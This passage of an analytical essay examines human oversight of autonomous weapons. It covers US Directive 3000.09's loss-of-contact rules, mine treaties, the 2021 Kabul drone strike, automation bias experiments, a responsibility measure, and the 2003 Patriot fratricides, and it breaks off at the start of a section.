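The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may track the target, time the shot and guide itself to the point of impact. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. Under this definition, a Ukrainian drone that finishes its dive on the vehicle its pilot marked is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target.

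The classification becomes doubtful when the software loses the marked object. Suppose that smoke hides a tank for three seconds and two similar tanks are visible when it clears. If the drone breaks off, the software has not chosen a target. If it dives at whichever tank most resembles the stored image, the software has chosen the target, using the pilot's choice only as an example. The pilot did not approve an attack on that particular tank. Human selection therefore ends when the weapon may replace the object a person chose with another that looks like it.

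Time has a similar effect on homing munitions that search for their target after launch. The directive counts these as semi-autonomous if the operators' tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. Keeping other objects out of view becomes harder as the delay grows. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second can be anywhere within 100 metres of its last known position after ten seconds. After a minute it can be anywhere within 600 metres, an area of 1.13 square kilometres, which is 36 times as large and far more likely to contain another vehicle.

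The classification also depends heavily on how people plan to use a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous systems "by doctrine and policy alone". If such a weapon loses contact, an order or a setting may be all that stops it from searching for new targets.

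### Directive 3000.09 and lost communications

The United States used to have an explicit rule for loss of contact. The first version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. An armed drone that lost its link could therefore return, wait, destroy itself or finish an approved attack, but it could not choose and attack a new target.

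The rule did not cover weapons like the Harpy that were autonomous to begin with. It was also only a condition for approval through the ordinary procedure, so a weapon that did not meet it could still go forward if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding.

The 2023 version, which Scharre (2023) describes in *NOTEWORTHY* as the first major update since 2012, no longer contains that sentence, though some of its effect survives elsewhere. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to function autonomously. A drone programmed to hunt by itself after losing contact has such a mode, so it still needs senior approval.

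The gap concerns drones that are not meant to select and attack targets on their own but whose software might do so anyway. The 2012 sentence covered them directly and gave testers a simple check, which was to cut the link and see whether the drone selected a new target. The later text relies on general duties to test weapons and reduce failures. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the directive's definition of failure still lists communications degradation and jamming as possible causes. But under the same definition, minimising failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". An official could reasonably read that as permission to accept some risk after contact is lost.

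Another provision became stricter. The 2012 wording required a weapon that could not complete an engagement within the intended time to stop or "seek" additional input from a human operator. The 2023 wording requires it to stop or "obtain" that input, and the limits now include geographic area and other constraints as well as time. A weapon that has lost contact could seek input by transmitting a request that nobody receives, but under the newer wording it has to stop because it cannot obtain any.

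*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes the 2012 version of this provision as a "classical reference to direct control", meaning control that depends on a person's input during operation. That description fits a weapon with a working communication link. For a weapon out of contact, the provision amounts to an automatic stop that people set beforehand. The stop takes effect only when the weapon cannot stay within its limits, and losing contact does not by itself breach any of them. A weapon that is out of contact but still within its assigned area and time can therefore continue without violating the provision.

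The 2023 text also widened an exemption that lets supervised defensive weapons follow the ordinary procedure. In 2012, the exemption covered weapons that defended manned installations, or manned platforms from on board. It now also covers networked defences located away from the installation they protect, and weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. Supervisors of these weapons are more likely to need a long-distance link than a ship's crew with a console. The exemption therefore now includes more weapons that can lose contact, and the 2023 text no longer has the sentence about losing contact.

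The definition of a supervised weapon may compensate for this, because it requires that operators be able to intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even when the weapon system fails. Since degraded communications count as a cause of failure, a weapon that can only be stopped over an easily jammed radio arguably does not qualify. The Department of Defense does not state this conclusion, and a programme office under time pressure might not draw it.

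These provisions may not last. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a 90-day mandate, which would have expired on 3 September if counted from the signature. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending.

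Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would manage the risks of a policy revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He described the existing policy as ensuring that weapons stay within geographic limits and "allow for termination". A revision could keep both features and still leave open what happens when a termination command cannot reach the weapon.

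### What states agreed about mines

Both versions of the directive exclude mines, but states wrote loss-of-contact rules for mines long before they discussed autonomous weapons. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers sea mines that explode on contact. It forbids states to lay unanchored ones unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

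The torpedo provision resembles the rule that a weapon may finish an approved attack but not start another. If the torpedo misses the ship the crew chose, it may not go on to sink something else. The drafters allowed drifting mines an hour without control and then required them to disable themselves.

The rules for anchored mines were more lenient. States promised to do their utmost to make these mines harmless within a limited time and, if the mines were no longer under surveillance, to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. Unlike an anchored mine, which threatens a known area, a drifting mine threatens whatever it floats towards. The distinction carries over to modern weapons, since a loitering munition that can wander after losing contact resembles a drifting mine more than an anchored one, unless something confines it to its area.

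Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, sets rules for mines on land. An anti-personnel mine placed by hand must either disable itself after a time or lie in a marked area that military personnel monitor and that is fenced or otherwise protected to keep civilians out. Most states have since banned anti-personnel mines altogether under a separate 1997 treaty.

Monitoring and self-destruction are alternatives under the protocol. The people who monitor a minefield keep civilians out of it, rather than watching each mine and switching it off when a civilian approaches. This needs no link to the weapon, but it only works where soldiers hold the ground, so a crew cannot do the same for the area under a munition 40 km behind enemy lines.

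The protocol always requires self-destruction, with a backup, for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. The backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. Out of 10,000 scattered mines, up to 1,000 could fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and up to ten could still work after 120 days.

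These periods are far too long for a munition that flies for a few hours, but the method is useful. States agreed on a maximum failure rate, a deadline and an independent backup, rather than a general requirement that mines be safe. A rule for autonomous weapons could similarly specify how often a munition may fail to stop after losing contact, and how soon it must stop.

The protocol also excuses a state from its duties to fence, monitor and clear an area if enemy action forces it to give up control of that area. The drafters could hardly have required the impossible, but the exception applies just when nobody is left to keep civilians out. A rule that required contact with autonomous weapons "where feasible" would have the same weakness, because the requirement would lapse when the enemy jammed communications.

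### Restoring permission after an interruption

In practice, links cut in and out, though most loss-of-contact rules assume that a link either works or does not. A weapon therefore also needs a rule for when it may resume what it had to stop. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes one in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A weapon's "permission state", in his terms, is the set of actions that its software may carry out without fresh human input. Under his proposal, the weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence behind it degrades. It should regain the permission only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed that evidence, an operator has given new input, or some combination of these.

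Engineers use the same idea, called hysteresis, in thermostats. A heater that switched on just below 20 degrees and off just above it would click on and off all day, so a thermostat might switch it on at 19 and off at 21 instead. Oktenli worries about a weapon that switches repeatedly between having permission to attack and not having it.

In the earlier example of the munition and the radar, the link might keep cutting out. Under a simple rule, the munition may attack whenever the link is up. Under a slow-recovery rule, it loses permission as soon as the link fails and regains it only after ten unbroken seconds of contact and a new confirmation from the operator. The ten-second figure is invented, since Oktenli wants the threshold to vary with the weapon and the mission.

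| Time | Link | Simple rule | Slow-recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Fails | No attack | No attack |
| 12 s | Returns | May attack | No attack, count starts |
| 14 s | Fails | No attack | No attack, count resets |
| 20 s | Returns | May attack | No attack, count starts |
| 23 s | Fails | No attack | No attack, count resets |
| 30 s | Returns and holds | May attack | No attack, count starts |
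| 40 s | Still working | May attack | May attack if the operator confirms |

Under the simple rule, the munition could start a five-second dive at 12 seconds and lose its link two seconds later. The operator would have two seconds to get the picture back, notice the bus and respond. The munition would then either continue without supervision or break off, climb and try again at 20 seconds. Under the slow-recovery rule, it would keep circling until the operator had received ten seconds of steady video and looked at the target again.

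The new confirmation matters because the scene may have changed. Oktenli would tie each permission to the evidence that justified it, including the sensor image, the target track and the weapon's position. If the operator approved a strike on the radar before the interruption and the bus arrived during it, the old approval no longer applies.

He also wants testers to attack the recovery rule. US test procedures already call for electronic attack and for the study of degraded states, but he finds that they lack a record of how a weapon's permissions change while someone jams it in pulses. Such a record would show whether the weapon gets its permissions back too early.

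A waiting period protects better against accidental interruptions than against deliberate ones. If a link has a one-half chance of working in any given second, independently of earlier seconds, the chance that it works throughout a given ten-second period is about 1 in 1,000. If it works 90 per cent of the time, the chance is about 35 per cent, so a mildly faulty link will often pass the test, and perhaps it should. But a jammer who knows the threshold can switch off for ten seconds. He might do so when a decoy is transmitting, or when civilians are near the radar and a strike would embarrass the attacker. Against such an enemy, most of the protection comes from the operator's fresh look or an independent sensor.

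#### Does the rule invite jamming?

Oktenli considers the objection that if jamming takes away a weapon's permission to attack, an enemy will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. He replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors, navigation and communications, and that leaving a weapon with full authority does not defeat those attacks but "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would have designers decide in advance what a degraded weapon may still do. It might lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, track the target, relay data or move elsewhere. For some types of target, it might keep that permission if several independent onboard sensors agree.

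Jamming the communications link protects a radar from a munition that needs an operator's consent to attack. It does not stop a Harpy, which will still find and hit some radars without that consent. The user of the more restrained weapon is therefore at a real military disadvantage, which an enemy will notice.

However, continuous jamming gives away the jammer's position, and it disrupts the owner's radios, as Ukrainian units found with their own equipment. If the munition waits instead of leaving, the jammer also has to keep transmitting for as long as the munition can fly. This is much harder against a weapon that can circle for nine hours than against a small munition with 40 minutes of fuel. Oktenli adds that brief pulses of interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and can be harder to locate. If a weapon regained full permission after every pulse, the enemy could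 easily use pulses to influence when the weapon attacks.

The exception for targets that several on-board sensors confirm is the most effective answer to the sanctuary problem, because it lets the weapon attack through the jamming. But it is also a concession, since the weapon is then attacking out of contact, and a camera and a radar receiver can both detect an antenna without detecting that the bus is full. Oktenli's rule makes the conditions for attacking without a person in contact explicit, so that lawyers and testers can examine them before the weapon enters service. He does not claim that the rule keeps a person in contact. He offers a design argument without trial results, so it is still unknown how much less effective such a rule would make a weapon.

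A military that finds the loss too great can relax its loss-of-contact rule, perhaps with only a software update. Bell recalls that naval practice at the start of the First World War required warships to stop and search merchant ships and ensure the crew's safety before sinking them. Submarines were vulnerable on the surface, and from February 1915 German crews attacked Allied merchant ships near Britain without warning. The United States supported restoring the old rules between the wars, but it waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan in the Second World War.

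## What a person watching a weapon can see and judge

Even with no jamming, negligible delay and a live picture from launch to impact, the operator of the munition in the earlier example can judge the attack only if enough of the scene reaches them. A sensor measures the scene, software compresses the measurements into video, other software may label an object in it, and the operator forms a belief from what is on the screen. Each step loses information that later steps cannot recover from the picture alone.

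### From the sensor to the operator's belief

If a camera's picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 200 metres of ground, enough to take in the radar, the bus and the road, each pixel covers about 16 cm. From directly above, an adult's shoulders span roughly three pixels and a child's roughly two. Their difference in height, which would be obvious from the side, is not visible. The operator can zoom in until the view is 40 metres wide and the child's shoulders span about ten pixels, but then the road and anyone walking up it are outside the picture. A thermal camera also works at night, but it records heat rather than colour, so a red cross on a roof may not show up.

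Compression removes more detail. At 30 frames a second and full colour, video of 1,280 by 720 pixels needs about 660 million bits per second. To fit it into a link that carries 2 million, the figure used earlier for modest video, software must shrink the data about 330 times. It does this mostly by sending a complete picture only occasionally, sending the changes in between, and smoothing over fine detail. Film viewers rarely notice, but heavy compression can blur a small, faint figure moving beside a wall. A fibre-optic cable therefore helps a supervisor even where nobody is jamming, because it can carry a more detailed picture.

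Many systems then add a label. Recognition software compares part of the image with patterns from its training and gives each category a score, perhaps 0.55 for a missile launcher and 0.40 for a bus. If the screen shows only a box marked "launcher", the operator does not learn that "bus" scored nearly as high. The ICRC warns that such software does not understand meaning or context and makes mistakes that a human never would. A person with a clear picture may catch such mistakes, which is a good reason to have someone watch.

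How much an operator should trust a label depends on how common real targets are. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and 20 are launchers. The software recognises 90 per cent of the launchers but also mislabels 5 per cent of the other vehicles as launchers. It therefore marks 18 launchers and 49 other vehicles as launchers, so only 27 per cent of these labels are correct. An operator who has heard that the software mislabels only 5 per cent of other vehicles could easily expect the label to be nearly always right.

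Even a perfect image would not show who a person is or what he intends. An observer has to infer both to judge whether a man loading a car is a fighter or a neighbour.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The best-documented test of long observation is a US drone strike in Kabul during the American withdrawal. Crews flew the MQ-9 Reaper drones remotely, and people selected the target and ordered the strike, so the case tests monitoring rather than autonomy.

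Three days earlier, a suicide bombing at Kabul airport had killed 13 American troops and many Afghan civilians. U.S. Central Command (2021), which ran the operation, received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reapers were watching a compound that the command associated with the local branch of Islamic State when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. The strike cell, the team in charge of the attack, followed the car around the city for eight hours. At 4:51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport, and two minutes later a Hellfire missile hit it.

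The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

#### What the strike cell misread

*Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) compares the cell's interpretations with what reporters and the military later established. *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, by a former US official and published by Just Security, adds the identity of the man in the courtyard.

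| What the cell observed | How the cell interpreted it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| The Corolla's stop at a watched building | A visit to a terrorist safe house | A stop at the home of Ahmadi's boss |
| A black bag | Possible explosives, as in the airport bombing | A laptop bag |
| Containers going into the boot | Explosives | Most likely water |
| A man approaching the parked car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |
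| A large fireball after impact | A bomb in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

The military was slow to accept the first of these corrections. In September 2021, Central Command still said that the compound was "very definitely associated" with Islamic State and that militants had fired rockets from it the next day.

Most of the misreadings did not come from poor image quality. The cell correctly saw a bag and containers, but a sharper camera would not have shown what was inside the closed laptop bag.

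The length of the observation probably made the error worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cell began with a 5 per cent probability that the driver was an attacker, then saw six things it considered twice as likely from an attacker as from anyone else. Each observation doubles the odds, so after six the probability is 77 per cent. But if an aid worker is just as likely to do all six things, they are not evidence, and the probability should still be 5 per cent. Hours of watching can therefore increase confidence without increasing accuracy. The tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief is called confirmation bias.

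#### Why nobody stopped the missile for the children

Image quality mattered more in the courtyard. According to Savage and colleagues, one drone had the better angle into the courtyard but a grainy black-and-white picture, apparently from a thermal camera, while the other had a clearer colour picture but a poor view over the walls. Both looked down from overhead, which made people's heights hard to judge. About two and a half minutes before the explosion, a blurry shorter figure in white appeared briefly beside a taller one in black.

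Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led the official review, confirmed that a child was visible two minutes before launch. He called this "100 percent not obvious" and said an observer would have had to be looking for it. The strike cell had reported two adult men, but Said also told the New York Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before launch.

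Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts in a different place from the strike cell saw signs of children before the strike, but that their warning did not reach the operators in time. According to NZ Herald, knowing that a child was at the site would most likely have prompted at least some thought about a more thorough assessment. If so, the warning could have mattered even though everyone in the cell believed the driver was a terrorist.

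Military analysts recognised the deaths much faster than they had recognised the children. According to Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, they reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and concluded within three hours that the strike had killed at least three children. The comparison is not entirely fair, because by then they could see the aftermath. But they were also now looking for civilians, whereas the cell had been looking for a bomb before the strike.

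#### What the official review concluded

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his conclusion that the strike resulted from "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no violation of law. He thought the intelligence was probably sound and the mistake was connecting it to that house and car.

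The breakdown in communication was between people, and Said did not blame the link to the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the teams operating the aircraft could add context for the strike cell in Qatar only through secure chat. The military had continuous video but still failed to get a relevant observation to the person who could stop the attack.

Officials gave different accounts of whether there had been enough time. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, stressed that it "was not a rushed strike", but at the same briefing he said his forces had lacked the time to study the target's pattern of life. Said thought the schedule had made careful analysis difficult. These accounts can all be true, because eight hours is a long time to watch a car but may not be enough to find out who owns it. Even when a link delivers video continuously, somebody still has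 to check the video against other sources.

One disaster does not show how often observation fails. Strikes that crews call off because they notice a child rarely make the news, and one person who had watched many hours of drone footage in government wrote in Just Security of being impressed by operators' efforts to spare civilians. But in this case several aircraft, eight hours and a room full of analysts did not ensure sound judgement, and few supervisors of a loitering munition would have those resources.

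### Attention during long watches

The strike cell had a car to follow and a threat to worry about. The problem for supervisors of autonomous weapons will often be that they have almost nothing to do while the weapon works well.

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well people keep watch in the 1940s because radar operators were missing faint echoes. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Other researchers later found similar declines in many dull tasks, though the size depends a good deal on the task.

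Watching a munition circle for 40 minutes takes longer than that first half hour, and a supervisor may handle several in one shift. Reliable weapons make the task duller. If one dive in 200 is at the wrong object and a supervisor watches ten dives per shift, the supervisor will see a wrong one about once in 20 shifts. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation: engineers automate the routine work and leave people to monitor the machine, which people do badly, and people lose the practice they need to take over.

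Commanders can shorten watches and rotate operators. This requires more staff, and an operator who takes over halfway through has not seen who entered the building ten minutes earlier.

### Automation bias and advice about killing

An alert supervisor may still trust the machine too much. Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow the machine when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka and her colleagues demonstrated both errors in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. When an automated aid failed to announce events, students who had the aid missed far more of them than students who worked without one. Many also followed the aid when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable. Time pressure can make it even harder to question the machine, as it did for the US Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in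 2003.

#### Holbrook's two experiments

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond when a machine disagrees with them about a target. After a reminder that mistakes could kill children, participants played the operator of an armed drone for 12 rounds. In each round they saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it contained enemies or civilians.

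A robot then gave a random opinion, agreeing with the participant half the time regardless of who was right. The participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was correct.

The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online participants from a wider range of backgrounds.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
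|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Kept their identification when it agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

In the second experiment, participants who heard a random opinion that disagreed with theirs ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Hearing one that agreed raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although a random opinion gave them no reason to feel surer.

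Participants changed their answers less often when they had initially been right or had initially identified civilians. In the first experiment, people who kept their initial answers had started with an average confidence of about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who changed them. Participants who considered the robot intelligent were more likely to follow it. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a similar pattern in a study on telling real faces from synthetic ones, where people with a positive view of AI seemed more likely to be misled.

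Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not model how militaries identify targets. It tested memory of a brief flash, whereas a real operator could keep looking at the video, zoom in or ask a colleague. The participants were not trained soldiers, and they could not learn from experience that the robot's advice was useless. Some of their deference was sensible, since an unsure person should give weight to a second opinion unless they have reason to distrust it. The experiments are therefore poor evidence for how often a real operator would give way, but fairly good evidence that the gravity of a decision does not by itself make people resist bad advice.

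#### Whether professionals do better

Experts can still follow a machine too readily or stop paying attention to it, because experience only partly protects them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also cites Megan Stevenson's research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

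*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, says that excessive distrust of algorithms can do as much harm as excessive trust. A supervisor who habitually ignores correct warnings about a civilian bus is no safer than one who accepts every label. The paper gives reasons, including a lack of technical knowledge about AI, to expect military officers to be especially prone to automation bias. However, it describes both excessive trust and excessive distrust as "insufficiently tested" for military decision aids.

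A person supervising an autonomous weapon is probably more prone to automation bias than the participants in Holbrook's drone experiments were. Those participants had to enter an answer and then decide whether to fire, whereas a supervisor on the loop agrees with the machine by doing nothing. That takes no effort and doesn't show whether the supervisor thought about the decision.

### Measuring how much the person contributes

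*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of human responsibility, meaning a person's causal influence on the outcome rather than legal or moral blame. The measure is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the automation has measured, inferred and chosen.

For a weapon whose outcome Z is either an attack or no attack, and whose software gives each object a label Y, the measure is:

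Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a variable whose possible values have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while an event with a probability of 98 per cent has an entropy of about 0.14 bits because its outcome is nearly certain. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the attack that remains for someone who knows the label.

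The result ranges from 0, when the label always determines what happens, to 1, when the label makes no difference.

#### An operator who is in charge on paper

Suppose a munition examines 100 objects and labels 50 "radar" and 50 "harmless". It cannot attack without the operator's authorisation, and the operator may also order an attack on an object labelled "harmless". The operator formally makes every decision, but in practice authorises 49 of the 50 attacks on objects labelled "radar", refuses one, and orders no others.

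- The outcomes are 49 attacks and 51 non-attacks, which is nearly an even split, so H(Z) is almost exactly 1 bit.
- For objects with the label "harmless", the outcome is certain and the remaining uncertainty is 0.
- For objects with the label "radar", the chance of an attack is 98 per cent and the remaining uncertainty is about 0.14 bits.
- Each label applies to half the objects, so H(Z|Y) is half of 0.14, or about 0.07 bits.

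The operator's responsibility is 0.07 divided by 1, or about 7 per cent. If they had refused ten attacks instead of one, it would have been about 37 per cent. If they had refused none, it would have been zero, even though they had formally made 100 decisions.

#### Why a perfectly rational operator may contribute little

Such low figures can arise without automation bias. Douer and Meyer calculate responsibility for an ideal operator who knows exactly how good the machine is and optimally combines its label with their own observation. The result depends mostly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects.

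Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well an observer can tell targets from non-targets. It is the distance between the average readings for the two groups, in standard deviations. If targets and non-targets are equally common, an observer with a d′ of 1 can classify about 69 per cent of objects correctly, and one with a d′ of 3 about 93 per cent.

In the main example, the operator's responsibility is below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator's responsibility is between 40 and 60 per cent if both are good, and between 60 and 80 per cent if both are poor, because a weak machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind. These figures assume that the designers and the operator agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. If an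 operator cares far more about sparing civilians than the software's settings reflect, they will overrule even a superior machine more often, and their responsibility will rise.

The calculation gives the same result whether the operator must approve an attack or can only veto it, because an ideal operator makes the same choice either way. The difference matters much more for real operators, who get tired and distracted.

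Douer and Meyer conclude that a person contributes significantly only by adding something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. A supervisor who sees only the munition's own camera feed is largely checking the machine's work against the evidence the machine used. A communication link that also carries a second view from a scout drone, or a report from someone on the ground, may therefore add more than one that carries a sharper version of the same picture. The video of the bus added independent information because the munition was matching only radio emissions.

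They also expect that future weapons will "almost certainly" be better than people at telling combatants from non-combatants. They offer no evidence for this, and the ICRC's warning about software that lacks context is a reason to doubt it. If they are right, people who mainly want fewer wrongful deaths may prefer operators to defer to the machine. People who think a human being must make the decision to kill will object even if the machine makes fewer mistakes, and measuring responsibility cannot settle that disagreement.

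#### What the measure leaves out

The measure tracks how much an operator changes the outcome, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. An operator who ignores the munition and decides every attack by coin toss scores 100 per cent. An operator who studies each object carefully and independently reaches the same conclusion as the munition every time scores zero, as does someone who approves everything without looking. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the operator failed to exercise oversight.

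The measure also gives every decision equal weight. The one refusal in the example raised the operator's score to only 7 per cent, even though it might have saved a bus full of people.

The formula also mostly omits control exercised before launch. Someone chose the area, the target profile and the threshold at which the software classifies something as a radar, but the formula counts the effects of those choices as the automation's contribution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a broader standard, under which the system's behaviour must respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A weapon might meet both conditions through careful preparation even if the operator on duty almost never changes an outcome.

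Douer and Meyer leave out time, workload and stress, and they assume that the abilities of person and machine stay constant. They also assume that the person and the machine observe unrelated features of the object, which is doubtful when both rely on the same camera. Each of these simplifications tends to overstate the operator's responsibility, so it could be even lower for a tired person who sees the same picture as the machine and has four seconds to decide.

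### How far training, design and staffing help

Good supervision is still possible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies for automation bias. Organisations can make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, show a range instead of a single answer, and require a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. They can also limit workloads and audit a sample of agreements for signs of rubber-stamping.

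Said's review of the Kabul strike recommended a procedure to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a better check for civilians before a strike. He limited these recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities. Just Security found that limit hard to justify because the misreadings came from methods the military also uses in other operations.

Evidence on how well these remedies work for lethal decisions is thin, and some of it is discouraging. Participants in Holbrook's experiments had to commit to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, which is the first remedy on the list, and the robot warned them that it could make mistakes. Most still changed their answers when it disagreed. The two measures were therefore not enough for people who were unsure of what they had seen, although more people might have changed their answers without them.

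Changes to the interface had a small effect. In the second experiment, people reversed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid robot and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Making the interface less human may reduce misplaced trust slightly, but most of it remains.

Training may do more if it improves people's ability to judge the picture, since participants who were confident or correct more often kept their initial judgment when the machine disagreed. But the experiments did not test training, and confidence without skill would only make people stubborn. An operator needs practice with cases in which the machine is wrong, and feedback about which cases those were. Holbrook's participants got the practice but not the feedback.

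More staff did not save the people in the courtyard, but an observer with a narrower task might have. Said found the child when he reviewed the video looking for civilians. A team could give one person the sole job of looking for civilians, tell that person nothing about why the driver is a suspect, and let them stop the attack directly instead of typing into a chat window. Just Security recommends a related practice, red-teaming, in which some team members are assigned to argue against the team's conclusion. The observer would still depend on the camera's angle and resolution, and would need to notice a blurred figure within about two minutes. Each weapon would also need another alert person, which armies hoping to use fewer personnel will not welcome.

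Militaries could at least measure how often operators catch mistakes. Airport X-ray machines insert images of imaginary weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags, which keeps screeners alert and records how many they find. Testers could insert wrong labels in the same way during exercises with real operators and real video. If operators caught 30 out of 100, a commander could roughly estimate what share of such errors supervision catches when the link is working. However, testers can only insert mistakes they have thought of. Before the Kabul strike, for example, they would more likely have included a hidden child than a laptop bag in an exercise.

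## Time to intervene and the number of weapons one person can supervise

A person who recognises a mistaken attack can prevent it only if the stop command takes effect before the weapon hits. Whether it does depends on how long the person needs to respond, how long the attack lasts and how many other weapons need attention at the same time.

### When a stop command arrives in time

The intervention window is the time between the first sign that someone should stop a strike and the last moment at which they can. A veto is useful only if every step leading to it fits inside that window:

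picture delay + noticing + judging + command delay + execution < intervention window

In the example of the munition and the bus, suppose a dive lasts 25 seconds, the bus is in view from the start, and the operator can stop the munition until the very end. All times here are illustrative.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator | 1 |
| The operator notices the bus | 3 |
| The operator judges whether to stop the attack | 10 |
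| The operator sends the command and it reaches the munition | 2 |
| The munition breaks off while the operator watches | 1 |
| Total | 17 |

The operator saves the bus with 8 seconds to spare.

Suppose a second munition dives at the same moment at another radar that also has a bus beside it. The operator turns to the second munition once the first has broken off. By then only 8 seconds remain and the review needs 17, so the second munition hits its target. The operator could have stopped both only if the second dive had begun at least 9 seconds after the first.

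A better link would not solve this problem. Removing all three seconds of delay would cut each review to 14 seconds, but two reviews would still take 28. The operator spends most of that time judging, and rushing makes them more likely to accept whatever the machine has chosen.

The time to intervene can also be much shorter than the dive. If the bus arrives ten seconds after the dive begins, the operator has 15 seconds left and cannot stop the attack in time, even when supervising a single munition.

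### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its computers sort the objects on its radar into categories, and according to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the results as icons on a screen. The system also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft, a technique called identification friend or foe (IFF).

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a US fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it.

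Such mistakes affected few flights but made up a sizeable share of firings. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, put the number of coalition flights at 41,000, or about 20,000 for each aircraft lost to a Patriot. But according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft.

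#### What the crews were supposed to do

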